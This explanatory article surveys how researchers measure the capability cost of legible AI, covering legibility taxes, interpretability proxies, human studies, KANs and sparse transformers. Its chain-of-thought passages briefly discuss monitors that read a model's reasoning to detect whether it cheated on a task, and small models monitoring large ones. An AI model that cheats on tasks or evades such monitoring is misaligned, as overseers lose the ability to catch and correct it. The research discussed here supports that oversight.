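# Measuring what human-understandable AI costs in capability

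## What does it mean to say that a legible AI system costs capability?

Legibility, in artificial intelligence (AI), is how well a specified reader, either a person or another machine, can follow or check a system's output, reasoning or inner workings. Most current AI systems are machine-learning models, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a training procedure fits to data. Training usually rewards only right answers. A large model can have billions of parameters, so its builders may be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer, even if it works well. Researchers call a model a black box if people cannot follow its computation directly.

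A legibility constraint is a requirement, beyond giving right answers, meant to make an AI system easier for people to understand or check. For example, developers may use only simple kinds of model, or change the training to favour answers people can check. The system may then make more mistakes, or need more computing power ("compute") to make as few as it would without the constraint. These extra mistakes or this extra compute are the capability cost. Published estimates of it range from zero to most of the improvement from training, partly because researchers use the term for different measurements.

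### Where the requirement applies

A developer can require legibility of the final output, of the reasoning a system writes down on the way, or of the machinery inside.

A legible final output is like a clear court opinion. A reader can check the argument in the opinion without knowing what went through the judge's mind. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a study from the AI company OpenAI, points out that we ask courts for clear opinions to build trust in their decisions. The study separates legibility from explainability, which is an account of how a model really reached its answer, right or wrong. A system can have either without the other.

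Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is like a pupil's rough working in an exam, where a teacher may notice that the pupil guessed even if the final answer is correct. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) treats the chain of thought as evidence about behaviour, useful to the extent that a monitor can predict from it, for example, whether the model cheated on a task.

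A risk score that a doctor adds up by hand, with so many points for age and so many for an earlier stroke, has legible inner workings because the score is the whole model. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe such scoring systems as small enough to memorise. Neural networks, the large webs of simple computing units behind language models, are much harder to understand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models in which most of the connections between units are zero; in the sparsest, about one connection in a thousand was nonzero. They could then trace how one model uses 12 units and 9 connections to close a quotation in computer code with the right kind of quotation mark.

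Requiring a model's solution to be legible need not constrain the reasoning that produces it, just as a judge can deliberate messily and still write a clear opinion. Kirchner and colleagues used a single text as both the model's reasoning and its checkable solution, and they concede that this may make their measured trade-off "overly pessimistic."

### The difference between two bests

To define the cost, fix a task, a measure of performance, a measure of legibility and a budget B, which covers compute, data and whatever else is scarce. Let best(B) be the highest performance of any system that a developer could build within B. Let best(B, ℓ) be the highest performance among those same systems once we discard every one whose legibility falls below a level ℓ. Then

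capability cost at (B, ℓ) = best(B) − best(B, ℓ).

This quantity cannot be negative, because every system considered for the second term is also considered for the first. If the best system overall is legible, the cost is zero. Raising ℓ can only shrink the set of systems considered for the second term, so the cost either stays the same or grows.

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, make the same point using learning theory. They take a set H of possible classifiers (models that sort cases into categories) and the subset of H that somebody judges interpretable. The lowest error in H is never higher than the lowest error in the subset. Because the proof does not require a definition of "interpretable", the result is very general, but it does not show how large the gap between the two errors is.

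We also can't use it to predict what an experiment will find, because an experiment compares the models that two teams managed to train, not the best models that exist. Dziugaite and colleagues split a trained model's error into two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best model in the set of allowed models. Estimation error is the extra error from having to choose a model using limited data. A constraint can raise approximation error but can't lower it. It can lower estimation error, because a very flexible set of models leaves more room for overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training data that do not recur in new cases.

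As an invented example, suppose the best flexible model for some task has a 4% error rate and the best legible one has 6%. Trained on a few hundred examples, the flexible learner's error rate is 7 points above its best and the legible learner's is 3 points above. Their error rates are then 11% and 9%, so the measured cost of legibility is minus 2 points. With more data, both of these gaps, called estimation errors, shrink, and the measured cost rises towards plus 2. (For sets of models with a finite "VC dimension" d, a standard measure of flexibility, estimation errors are at most of the order of the square root of d/m, where m is the number of examples.) Finding no cost on a small dataset is therefore weak evidence about the cost on a large one.

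The negative cost in that example can also be misleading. An unconstrained developer could have used the legible model and, with so little data, should have. For that data budget and those two candidates, the cost as defined above is therefore zero. In general, a negative measured cost means that the unconstrained system used as the baseline was not the best one available.

Training is a search that may stop well short of the best model in the set it is searching, so a constraint can help by narrowing the search or hurt by making it much harder. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example of the harder case. Take a rule made of three conditions joined by "or", where each condition is a list of yes/no facts joined by "and". People can read such a rule, but no efficient method can learn rules of this form in general unless RP = NP, which is an open question in the theory of computation. Learning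 becomes feasible if the method may instead output an equivalent but far longer formula, built from up to (2n)³ derived facts where the original problem had n. With ten original facts, that is up to 8,000. Both formulas give the same answers, so requiring the shorter one loses no accuracy and only adds computing time. A similar slowdown occurs in practice with decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes/no questions. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) found that GOSDT, a method that searches for very small trees, took up to two orders of magnitude more computing time than the usual method.

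Making a system legible sometimes sacrifices almost no capability, because a problem can have many equally good solutions. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) named this multiplicity of good models "Rashomon". If many different models come near the lowest possible error, some of them may well be simple, and *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) sets out assumptions under which a simpler model about as accurate as the best must exist. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) limits the argument to noisy problems. Good models are plentiful when chance plays a large part in the outcome, as in predicting who will reoffend, but they may not be when the input determines the answer, as in recognizing whether a photograph shows a chair.

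Legibility can help people improve a system's data, a benefit the definition leaves out. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) recounts that the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results allowed the team to correct the data and make significantly better predictions. A same-budget comparison misses this gain because it keeps the data fixed.

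### One gap in several units

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a baseline answers 90% of test questions correctly and its legible counterpart answers 85%. These two scores yield all of the following:

| Unit | Extra assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy points | none | 5 points |
| Share of the baseline's accuracy | none | 5.6% |
| Increase in errors | none | 50% |
| Share of the training gain lost | both started at 60% | 17% |
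| Share of the training gain lost | both started at 80% | 50% |
| Compute needed to catch up | errors fall quickly with compute | 3.9 times |
| Compute needed to catch up | errors fall slowly with compute | 58 times |

An advocate of legibility can truthfully write that the system keeps 94% of the baseline's accuracy, and a sceptic that it makes 50% more mistakes. The first three rows are calculated from the two scores alone, but the others need more information. The share of the training gain depends on the model's starting score. The last two rows assume that the error rate is proportional to compute raised to the power −a, so cutting errors from 15% to 10% takes 1.5 to the power 1/a times as much compute. This multiplier is 3.9 when a = 0.3 and 58 when a = 0.1. If the legible system's accuracy levels off below 90%, the multiplier does not exist, because no amount of compute will close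 the gap.

The right unit depends on the purpose. A hospital probably cares about the extra errors, and whoever pays for the computers cares about how many times more compute the system needs. Comparing one study's percentage points with another's compute multiplier is misleading. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the gap that Kirchner and colleagues found as 60% accuracy against 80%, which is 20 points or a doubling of errors. Gao and colleagues hold capability roughly level and report compute. Their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more of it, in training and in use, than ordinary models of comparable capability. OpenAI's work on chains of thought uses "monitorability tax" in one passage for the extra compute that a smaller, easier-to-monitor model needs to match a larger one, and in another for the small loss of capability when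 compute is equal.

The choice of baseline can even reverse the sign of the measured cost. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines an "alignment tax" as a model's score before safety training minus its score afterwards. If the model in the example started at 60% and reached 85% through legibility training, that formula gives a tax of minus 25 points, a large gain. Measured against the 90% that training for accuracy alone would have reached, the cost is plus 5 points. Only the second figure is a capability cost in the sense defined here, because the first includes improvements that any training would have brought.

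### Costs that never show up in a test score

Kirchner and colleagues call accuracy lost in this way a "legibility tax". The term comes from the broader "alignment tax", which means any additional cost of aligning an AI system, roughly of making it behave as people intend. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, divided that cost into three types in his 2022 post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

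A performance tax is a loss on some capability compared with an unaligned baseline. Leike notes that the tax can be negative, since alignment training has sometimes raised benchmark scores. He prefers to measure it in money rather than benchmark points, based on the extra compute a model needs when it runs to recover the lost performance. If the model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs the best of four answers on a tenth of tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%, although counting only the three additional answers, as in his first case, would give 30%.

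A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning a model, such as researchers' time, compute, and payments to people who rate outputs. Leike roughly guessed that the tax for InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, was 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. The third kind of tax is time to deployment. Turning GPT-3 into a sufficiently aligned product took about nine months, and by the time Leike wrote his post, OpenAI could do the equivalent in three.

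The tolerable tax depends on what the AI system is used for. Leike argues that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can move to a rival. For systems that do alignment research, he thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable. If such research would otherwise take 1% of the cost of developing a new system, a 1,000% tax raises that share to 11% of the original cost.

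The division is useful for legibility because a study can find no performance tax without measuring the other two. Rudin and colleagues deny that interpretable models are generally less accurate, but they list several reasons why such models can be harder to build. The optimisation may be computationally hard. The model tends to expose faults in the data, and fixing them improves the result but delays deployment. Experts may also need several rounds to agree on what "interpretable" should mean for their problem. Gao and colleagues spent roughly a researcher's working day on each circuit they interpreted by hand, in addition to the compute.

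### Two opposed claims

Some researchers argue that making a model legible usually doesn't reduce its capability. In a 2018 paper, Rudin called the supposedly necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. In a 2021 survey, Rudin and colleagues found no scientific evidence for a general trade-off when they considered the whole process of turning data into knowledge. They acknowledged that accuracy almost always trades off against sparsity, meaning fewer rules or variables, particularly in extremely small models, but they didn't equate sparsity with interpretability.

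The opposite claim is that legibility reduces capability. Breiman listed "the conflict between simplicity and accuracy" among the main lessons of his field, and thought that accurate prediction generally required more complex methods. Gao and colleagues think their sparse neural networks are unlikely ever to match the capabilities of the most advanced systems, because sparse networks are so inefficient to train and run.

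*Improving Explanations* (2026) describes the existence of the trade-off as contentious. It reports one side's view that researchers seldom observe the trade-off in practice, largely because they have no objective measure of interpretability.

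## What counts as human-understandable, and who or what decides?

Before researchers can calculate how much capability a system loses by being legible, they must decide how to measure legibility. Some count the rules in a model. Others ask a language model to rate how easily a person could follow a text, check whether a weaker model can finish a half-written solution, or time people as they predict a system's answers. These measures can rank the same systems differently, so the calculated loss can depend on which measure researchers choose.

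*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts such tests into three levels by how closely they resemble real use. In an application-grounded evaluation, people do a real task with the system, such as diagnosing patients. A human-grounded evaluation can use lay people and a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output for a given case. A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people, and the researcher instead computes a proxy for human understanding, such as the number of rules.

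Experiments on real tasks give the strongest evidence and cost the most. Doshi-Velez and Kim think a proxy is most appropriate once human experiments have validated it, but they also allow proxies when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. They recommend that the claim match the evaluation. A researcher who has only counted rules can claim to have built a model with fewer rules, but not one that doctors understand better. By the same reasoning, a study that defines legibility as a rule count measures how much capability is lost by having few rules.

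### Measures of the model itself

The easiest measures to apply are counts of the lines in a set of rules, the features (input facts) a model uses, or the nonzero connections in a neural network. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) counts the operations needed to work out a model's output for one case. For a decision tree, this number varies because different cases follow different branches. For logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability, it is the same for every case.

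Counts of parts are exact and easy to build into training, but they treat every part as equally hard to understand. Gao and colleagues measured the size of the circuits in their sparse language models. They call size "only a proxy for interpretability" and interpreted some circuits by hand as a check.

Researchers also treat whole classes of model as understandable, and logistic regression is a common example. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) compared it with a linearised version in a user survey. Respondents used a model's coefficients to predict how its output would change. With the linearised version, they predicted the direction of the change slightly better and its size far better. In an ordinary logistic model, the same change in a feature moves the probability by different amounts depending on the starting probability. Only one respondent found the standard model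 easier, and most chose neither.

For neural networks, a researcher can ask whether each part has a short explanation. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, apply this test to single weights, the numbers attached to individual connections. The models they examine include a sparse model from Gao and colleagues. They set a weight to zero and record where in a body of text the model's predictions change most. A language model uses those places to generate up to 100 rules, written as short pieces of code, for when the weight matters, such as when the current word is "import" or "from".

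To score a rule, they remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies. "Recovery" is the share of the lost performance that this restores. They then do the opposite, keeping the weight only where the rule does not apply, and call the share restored the "inverse". The score is

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse).

A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text. Without the limit on how much text a rule can apply to, a rule that always applied would get a perfect score without explaining anything.

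Many rules worked only on the text they were written from. On that text, 37% of the nonzero weights in the Gao model passed, against 12% in Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model. On ten fresh samples, 15% and 0.4% passed reliably. In the closest comparison, between a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture and training text, 9.6% of the sparse model's weights passed and 1.5% of the dense model's. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the models.

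By this definition, about 85% of the nonzero weights in the Gao model lack a reliable short explanation, although Gao and colleagues could trace complete circuits for some behaviours in models of this kind. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also regard the zero weights as trivially interpretable, since they do nothing. If these count, about 99% of all the model's weights pass, because roughly 99% are zeros. The scoring involves no human readers. It tests when a weight matters but not what the weight does, and the rules can refer only to nearby text, so a weight with a subtler role fails even if a person could describe it.

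### Ratings and weaker readers

Counting parts is less useful for a chain of thought, because a very short text can leave out all the reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes two ratings from 0 to 4. "Legibility" measures whether a person could follow the text, from 0 for gibberish to 4 for text that is easy to follow throughout. "Coverage" measures whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. A language model assigns both scores using a written rubric, and the researchers convert them to percentages of the maximum. They include only correct answers, on tasks hard enough that the model being tested probably needed to write out its reasoning.

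The rubric's worked examples involve finding the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. A chain of thought that mentions only the need to compute the square root of 25 gets 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because it omits where the 25 came from. A complete derivation in German gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage if the question was in English. Wrong turns don't lower either score. For example, a correct derivation followed by an appeal to an imaginary "law of triangles" gets full marks as long as the final answer is right.

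Emmons and colleagues assume the reader is the person who asked the question, and think a monitor should flag an unexpected change of language. They concede that this rule may not suit translation tasks. It may also exaggerate how much capability is lost by making reasoning legible. If a model reasoned better in German, forcing it to use English would reduce its accuracy even when the reader knew German or had a translator. The scoring can also be too lenient, because a long, meandering text can score 4 even if few people would have time to check it.

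Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the rater also influences the standard, because its abilities implicitly determine which steps a chain of thought may skip. They advise against training models on the scores, since a measure tends to become less reliable once it is a target. Because the rater scores only correct answers, two models' scores can come from different sets of problems.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, replace the rating with a test of whether a weaker model can use the text. They collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 openly available models, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions. Leading commercial models are absent because their makers release only summaries of the reasoning. The study compares five measures:

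- Length is the number of words or word fragments, or of steps, and shorter is better.
- Redundancy is the share of steps that closely resemble an earlier step, which a program judges by comparing numerical representations of their meaning.
- Backtracking is the number of steps at which the model reverses or changes its approach, as counted by another language model.
- Average continuation success is how often a weaker model gets the right answer when it sees only the beginning of the text, averaged over beginnings of different lengths.
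- Evenness of continuation is how widely the points at which the weaker model first succeeds are spread through the text. A text that gives everything away in one place scores low.

The weaker models were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B, with about 1 billion. They attempted only problems that all the large models had answered correctly, so that the texts being compared were about the same problems. The table gives the ranks of six of the 12 models, where 1 is the most legible.

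| Model | Accuracy | Length | Redundancy | Backtracking | Average continuation | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 1 | 4 | 11 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 11 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 2 |

The five measures rank the models very differently. Magistral-Small is second on length and last on average continuation, while OpenReasoning-32B is last on length and second on average continuation. No model is in the top three on all five. Even the two continuation measures are negatively correlated (−0.51).

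Long texts could do well on continuation just because they reveal the answer early, so Roytburg and colleagues recalculated the ranking using only beginnings that did not yet contain the answer. The new ranking agreed well with the old one (average correlation 0.84). The choice of weaker model also made little difference.

More accurate models tended to have lower average continuation success, with a correlation of −0.39. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 are among the most accurate models but rank first and third, which conflicts with the abstract's stronger claim that the highest-performing models rank lowest. The correlation does not measure how much capability a model loses when it is made legible, because the 12 models differ in size, data and training, and nobody imposed a legibility constraint on any of them.

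A model that continues a text well may still fail to find mistakes in it. When weak models judged whether mathematics solutions were correct, their warnings were more reliable for models with high continuation scores. The correlation was 0.90 for errors the researchers planted and 0.87 for errors that arose naturally. On the science questions, the relationship for planted errors disappeared once the researchers adjusted for length. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that the weak models lacked the facts they needed to check the reasoning.

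The study did not test how well people could use the texts, so continuation success is an unvalidated proxy for human understanding. The test is much closer to real use if a developer plans to have a small model monitor a large one, because the small model is then the intended reader.

### Tests with people

Human experiments can show which kinds of complexity slow readers down. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people sets of rules about the food preferences or medicines of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted the system's recommendation, checked a recommendation, or worked out whether changing one fact would change the result. The researchers recruited 900 people online but analysed only 367, mainly because many failed the practice questions, so the results describe people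 who could already do the task reasonably well.

Each extra line added about one second to the response time, and each newly defined concept about six, so a line count would miss most of the burden that new concepts impose. Repeating the same conditions in several lines had no clear effect on response time. Naming a recurring combination of conditions slowed people by 8 to 13 seconds, although Lage and colleagues had expected it to make them faster. None of these kinds of complexity had a clear effect on accuracy, perhaps because people were told to put accuracy before speed.

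Which model is easiest to understand also depends on the question people have to answer. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, people correctly worked out a decision tree's output in 717 of 930 cases, compared with 592 for logistic regression and 556 for a neural network. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. When people had to say what would happen after a change to the input, logistic regression was clearly easier than the neural network, with 579 correct answers compared with 499.

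*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) found that the most useful kind of explanation depended on the task and the time available. Faithful explanations, which match the model closely, were best for finding out whether it used a forbidden feature. For predicting the model's output, faithful explanations and sparse ones, which contain few parts, worked equally well when people had plenty of time, but sparse ones worked better under time pressure. A time limit can therefore be part of the definition of legibility, as in the study by Kirchner and colleagues, where people had 45 seconds to check a mathematics solution.

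People may also be able to predict a simple model's output without making better decisions with it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its inputs and output. The two-feature and eight-feature models were almost equally accurate and gave the same rounded predictions on ordinary apartments, so the researchers could change how legible the model was while keeping the quality of its advice nearly constant.

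In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box. That mattered because the model was usually more accurate than the participants. Participants also reported slightly more confidence in the simple, visible model, although their price estimates did not reflect it.

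People who could see the model's formula corrected one of its large errors less than people who could not. The researchers had invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, and the model's prediction was much too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom. The result held in a second experiment with prices closer to the American median. In a later experiment, the difference almost disappeared when a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual. The formula had apparently distracted people from the apartment itself, so some of the harm came from how the researchers presented the model.

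Dropping six features therefore barely reduced the model's accuracy in this case. Whether it made the model more legible depends on the test, because it helped people predict the model's output but did not help them decide when to rely on it.

In a newer experiment, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026, *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*) found that people can predict some very complex systems but fail to predict some very simple ones. The experiment assigned 1,250 people to 25 ways of ranking political posts on social media. Participants saw a ranked feed with no explanation, practised with feedback, and then predicted which of two new posts would rank higher. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

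Popowski and colleagues expected people to predict an algorithm correctly only when it followed an idea that comes readily to mind, formed a single concept, and applied that concept as people would. Five algorithms met all three conditions, including two that used the language model GPT-4o to rate writing quality and how factual a post sounded. People predicted these five correctly 85% of the time on average, and the hardest of them 80% of the time. The average for the other 20 was 54%, and none exceeded 62%. Those 20 included simple measures such as the number of first-person pronouns and the share of punctuation that was commas.

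People struggled with the comma count because they had to discover the rule from examples. If the researchers had told them the rule, they could probably have applied it easily, since participants who correctly described how their algorithm worked made 97.5% correct predictions. The test can also overstate understanding, because people can predict a system well without knowing how it works. Eight per cent of participants scored at least 80% with a largely or entirely mistaken idea of the algorithm, often because the feature they relied on happened to rise and fall with the real one.

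### When a cheap measure gets the cost wrong

A proxy for understandability can understate the capability loss when developers can satisfy it without helping any reader, and overstate the loss when it rules out systems that people can follow. The direction of the error is predictable if the proxy makes only one of these mistakes, because permitting more systems never increases the loss and permitting fewer never reduces it. Even then, a mistake affects the estimate only if it changes the best performance among permitted systems, so permitting an illegible system with poor accuracy has no effect.

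In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) give an example of understatement. They study concept bottleneck models, which first score an image on a list of named concepts, such as "orange underparts", and then classify it using only those scores. A common proxy for legibility is sparsity, the share of concepts that the model leaves inactive for a given image. One of their models for identifying birds left 98% of the concepts inactive, which made its explanations short, but they were mostly false. According to human labels, only 18% of the active concepts were present in the image.

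Among the 12 bird models they compare, the best with at least 80% of concepts inactive is 83.2% accurate. If at least half of the active concepts must also be correct, the best is 77.5% accurate. Measuring the loss of accuracy from sparsity alone therefore understates the loss from requiring both by 5.7 points, whatever the accuracy of the unconstrained baseline. If at least 95% of concepts must be inactive, the same 77.5% model is best with or without the correctness requirement, so the understatement disappears. Part of the 5.7 points may reflect training data, because the models with more correct concepts learned from human labels that the others did not receive.

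Panousis and Marcos also showed the active concepts to 50 people and asked whether the model had classified each image correctly. Average confidence in a method closely followed a combined score for sparsity, correct concepts and accuracy. Once they accounted for that score, sparsity had no detectable effect. But they measured trust by how strongly people believed the model was right, and a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer would also raise that belief, so the result doesn't show that people could tell right answers from wrong ones.

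The evidence that a measurement can overstate the loss of capability is less complete. A limit on the number of parameters would rule out the GPT-4o rankings that people predicted well in the experiment by Popowski and colleagues, but allow the ranking by comma count that people predicted badly. If the GPT-4o rankings were also better at some useful task, the limit would make it seem that predictability requires giving up more capability than it does. The experiment did not compare how well the algorithms performed such a task, so we can't use it to estimate the size of the error.

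Most proxies probably make both kinds of mistake, in which case the direction of the error depends on how accurate the particular systems are. In an invented example, three sets of rules and an unconstrained model predict whether borrowers will repay a loan, and the unconstrained model is right 92% of the time. A reader in this example needs one second for each line and six for each defined concept, roughly the increases that Lage and colleagues measured.

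| Model | Accuracy | Lines | Defined concepts | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 3 | 5 | 33 seconds |
| B | 86% | 7 | 2 | 19 seconds |
| C | 90% | 10 | 1 | 16 seconds |

A is the most legible and C the least when legibility is measured by number of lines. Measuring by reading time reverses the order, because A is short only by relying on five separate definitions. A five-line limit permits only A, which gives a capability loss of 8 points. A 20-second limit permits B and C, which gives a loss of 2 points. If reading time is the right measure, the line limit overstates the loss by 6 points.

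Now suppose that A is 91% accurate and everything else stays the same. The measured loss in accuracy is 1 point under the line limit and still 2 points under the time limit, so the line limit now understates the loss, even though both measures rank the three models for legibility as before. A researcher who knows that a proxy misclassifies some models also needs to know how accurate those models are to tell whether the proxy overstates or understates the loss.

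## How much computing power, data and model size should each side get?

A model's accuracy also depends on the resources its developers gave it. The capability cost compares the best systems a developer could build within the same budget, so a researcher has to decide which resources the budget covers. Giving both sides the same amount of one resource usually leaves another unequal. For example, two models with the same number of parameters can need very different amounts of computing power.

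### What each kind of match tells a developer

| Resource matched | Practical question | What the match can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | Which system is better if both must fit in the same memory? | The computing done with each parameter |
| Nonzero parameters | Which is better if people can inspect only so many connections? | Computing spent on the zeros |
| Training compute | Which is better for the same training bill? | The cost of every later use |
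| Training data | Which learns more from the same patients, loans or pages of text? | The computing needed to learn it |
| Inference compute (used each time the model answers) | Which is better for the same running bill? | The training bill |
| Running time | Which is better if users will wait equally long? | How far the result depends on the hardware and code |

*The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) argues that no single measure of efficiency is enough. For example, large models that activate only some of their parameters for each input run about as fast as much smaller models, so they look far less efficient when judged by parameter count than by running time. Running time is closest to what users experience, but it also depends on the chip, the quality of the code and how fast data reaches the model. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) warns that different measures can lead to opposite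 conclusions, and recommends reporting several, ideally as curves of accuracy against resources used.

Comparisons are most useful when both sides get the same amount of whatever resource is scarce. A hospital with 500 patient records should probably match data, and a company that answers a billion questions a day should match inference compute.

### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

A dispute about an unusual kind of neural network, the Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), shows how much the choice matters. In an ordinary network, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP), each connection multiplies its input by one number, and each unit passes the total through a fixed curve. In a KAN, each connection has its own curve, which is learned in training, and the units only add up the results. Choosing a KAN to make the model easier to understand is a legibility constraint, since people can plot the curves and sometimes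 replace them with familiar functions, which turns the network into a formula.

The curves need extra parameters and a great deal of extra arithmetic. Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *KAN or MLP*, derived both amounts. If each curve has G pieces of polynomial degree K, then, leaving out small terms, the amounts for each connection are:

| | Parameters | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| KAN | G + K + 3 | 9K(G + 1.5K) + 2G − 2.5K + 3 |
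| MLP | 1 | 2 |

With G = 3 and K = 3, each connection in a KAN has 9 parameters and takes 204 operations. A KAN with the same number of parameters as an MLP therefore has a ninth as many connections but does about 11 times as much arithmetic. Published examples show even larger gaps. *PowerMLP* (2024) compares a KAN that has 24 parameters and needs 564 operations with an MLP that has 25 parameters and needs 36. For image recognition, *A preliminary study on continual learning in computer vision using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) compares a KAN that needs 52.9 million operations with an MLP that needs 1.63 million, although their sizes differ by only about 300 parameters.

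Yu and colleagues trained KANs and MLPs at many sizes and compared them twice, once with equal parameters and once with equal operations. On eight tasks of learning a mathematical formula, the KAN did better on seven at equal parameters. At equal operations, it did better on two, worse on one and about the same on the other five. On CoLA, a test of whether English sentences are grammatical, the KAN seemed slightly better at equal parameters and the MLP seemed slightly better at equal operations. The MLP did better on all eight image datasets in both comparisons, and on six of eight datasets for general machine-learning tasks.

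Requiring a KAN therefore improved accuracy on the formula tasks under one way of matching the networks, made roughly no difference under the other, and reduced accuracy on images under both. When Yu and colleagues gave the MLP trainable curves like the KAN's, it equalled or beat the KAN on every formula task. The KAN's advantage seems to have come from the trainable curves themselves, rather than from their placement on the connections. Yu and colleagues did not test whether people understood either kind of network, so their results cover only accuracy.

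Later comparisons still disagree, partly because they hold different quantities equal between the two models, or none. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) gives a theoretical argument for the KAN. The number of parameters in a KAN with L layers of width W and grid size G grows as GW²L, while an MLP built to compute exactly the same function needs a number that grows as G²W⁴L. The ratio is GW², or about 300 for G = 3 and W = 10 if we ignore constants. But an MLP trained for a real task only has to be as accurate as the KAN, which may take far fewer parameters than reproducing its function exactly.

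*Kolmogorov Arnold Networks and Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026) reports better results for the KAN on very small problems. In cubing a number, the KAN's average squared error was 15 and the MLP's was 2,600, although the MLP used about 110 times as many operations. A gap that large on such an easy function may mean that the MLP was badly trained, and giving both models the same budget would not fix that.

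In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), the best MLP was slightly but consistently more accurate than the best KAN. The KAN was much smaller and trained faster, so the study considers a direct comparison unfair and also tests MLPs with about as many parameters as the KAN. It prefers the MLP only when performance is all that matters. *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) used KANs with about 16 times as many parameters as the MLPs on 12 tabular datasets. The KANs took more than 30 seconds to train, while the MLPs usually took five at most. The KANs also often took more than 100 milliseconds to make a prediction, compared with three for the MLPs. If a KAN is more accurate under those conditions, the extra parameters could be the reason.

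As of November 2026, no one had convincingly shown that KANs work at the scale of large language models, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026).

### Sparse language models at equal loss and at equal compute

The effect of matching is much larger for the sparse models of Gao and colleagues, which OpenAI published in November 2025. They are transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in Python code. A typical model has eight layers. Other OpenAI models wrote the training text, which contains about 35 billion tokens.

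After every training step, the program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It still calculates updates for the zeroed weights, so a weight can return if its update is large enough. Training works much better if the model starts with all its connections and loses them gradually, so the share of nonzero weights falls steadily over the first half of training. A milder rule lets only about a quarter of the units' outputs be nonzero at a time.

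To measure legibility, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, the model must choose whether to close a list with one bracket or two. In another, it must choose between `.add` and `+=`, depending on whether a variable was set to a set or a string earlier in the code.

For each task, a second program searches for the smallest set of the model's units that can still reach a chosen level of performance. The usual target is a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%. The program switches a unit off by fixing its output at its average value, and it learns which units to switch off by balancing errors on the task against the number of units left. The remaining units and their connections form the circuit for that task. A model counts as more legible if its circuits have fewer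 connections, averaged over the 20 tasks. As a check, the researchers switched off only the circuit, and the model became much worse at the task.

They then compared a sparse model with a dense one, whose weights are nearly all nonzero. Both had the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its main stage of training. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's at any given level of task performance.

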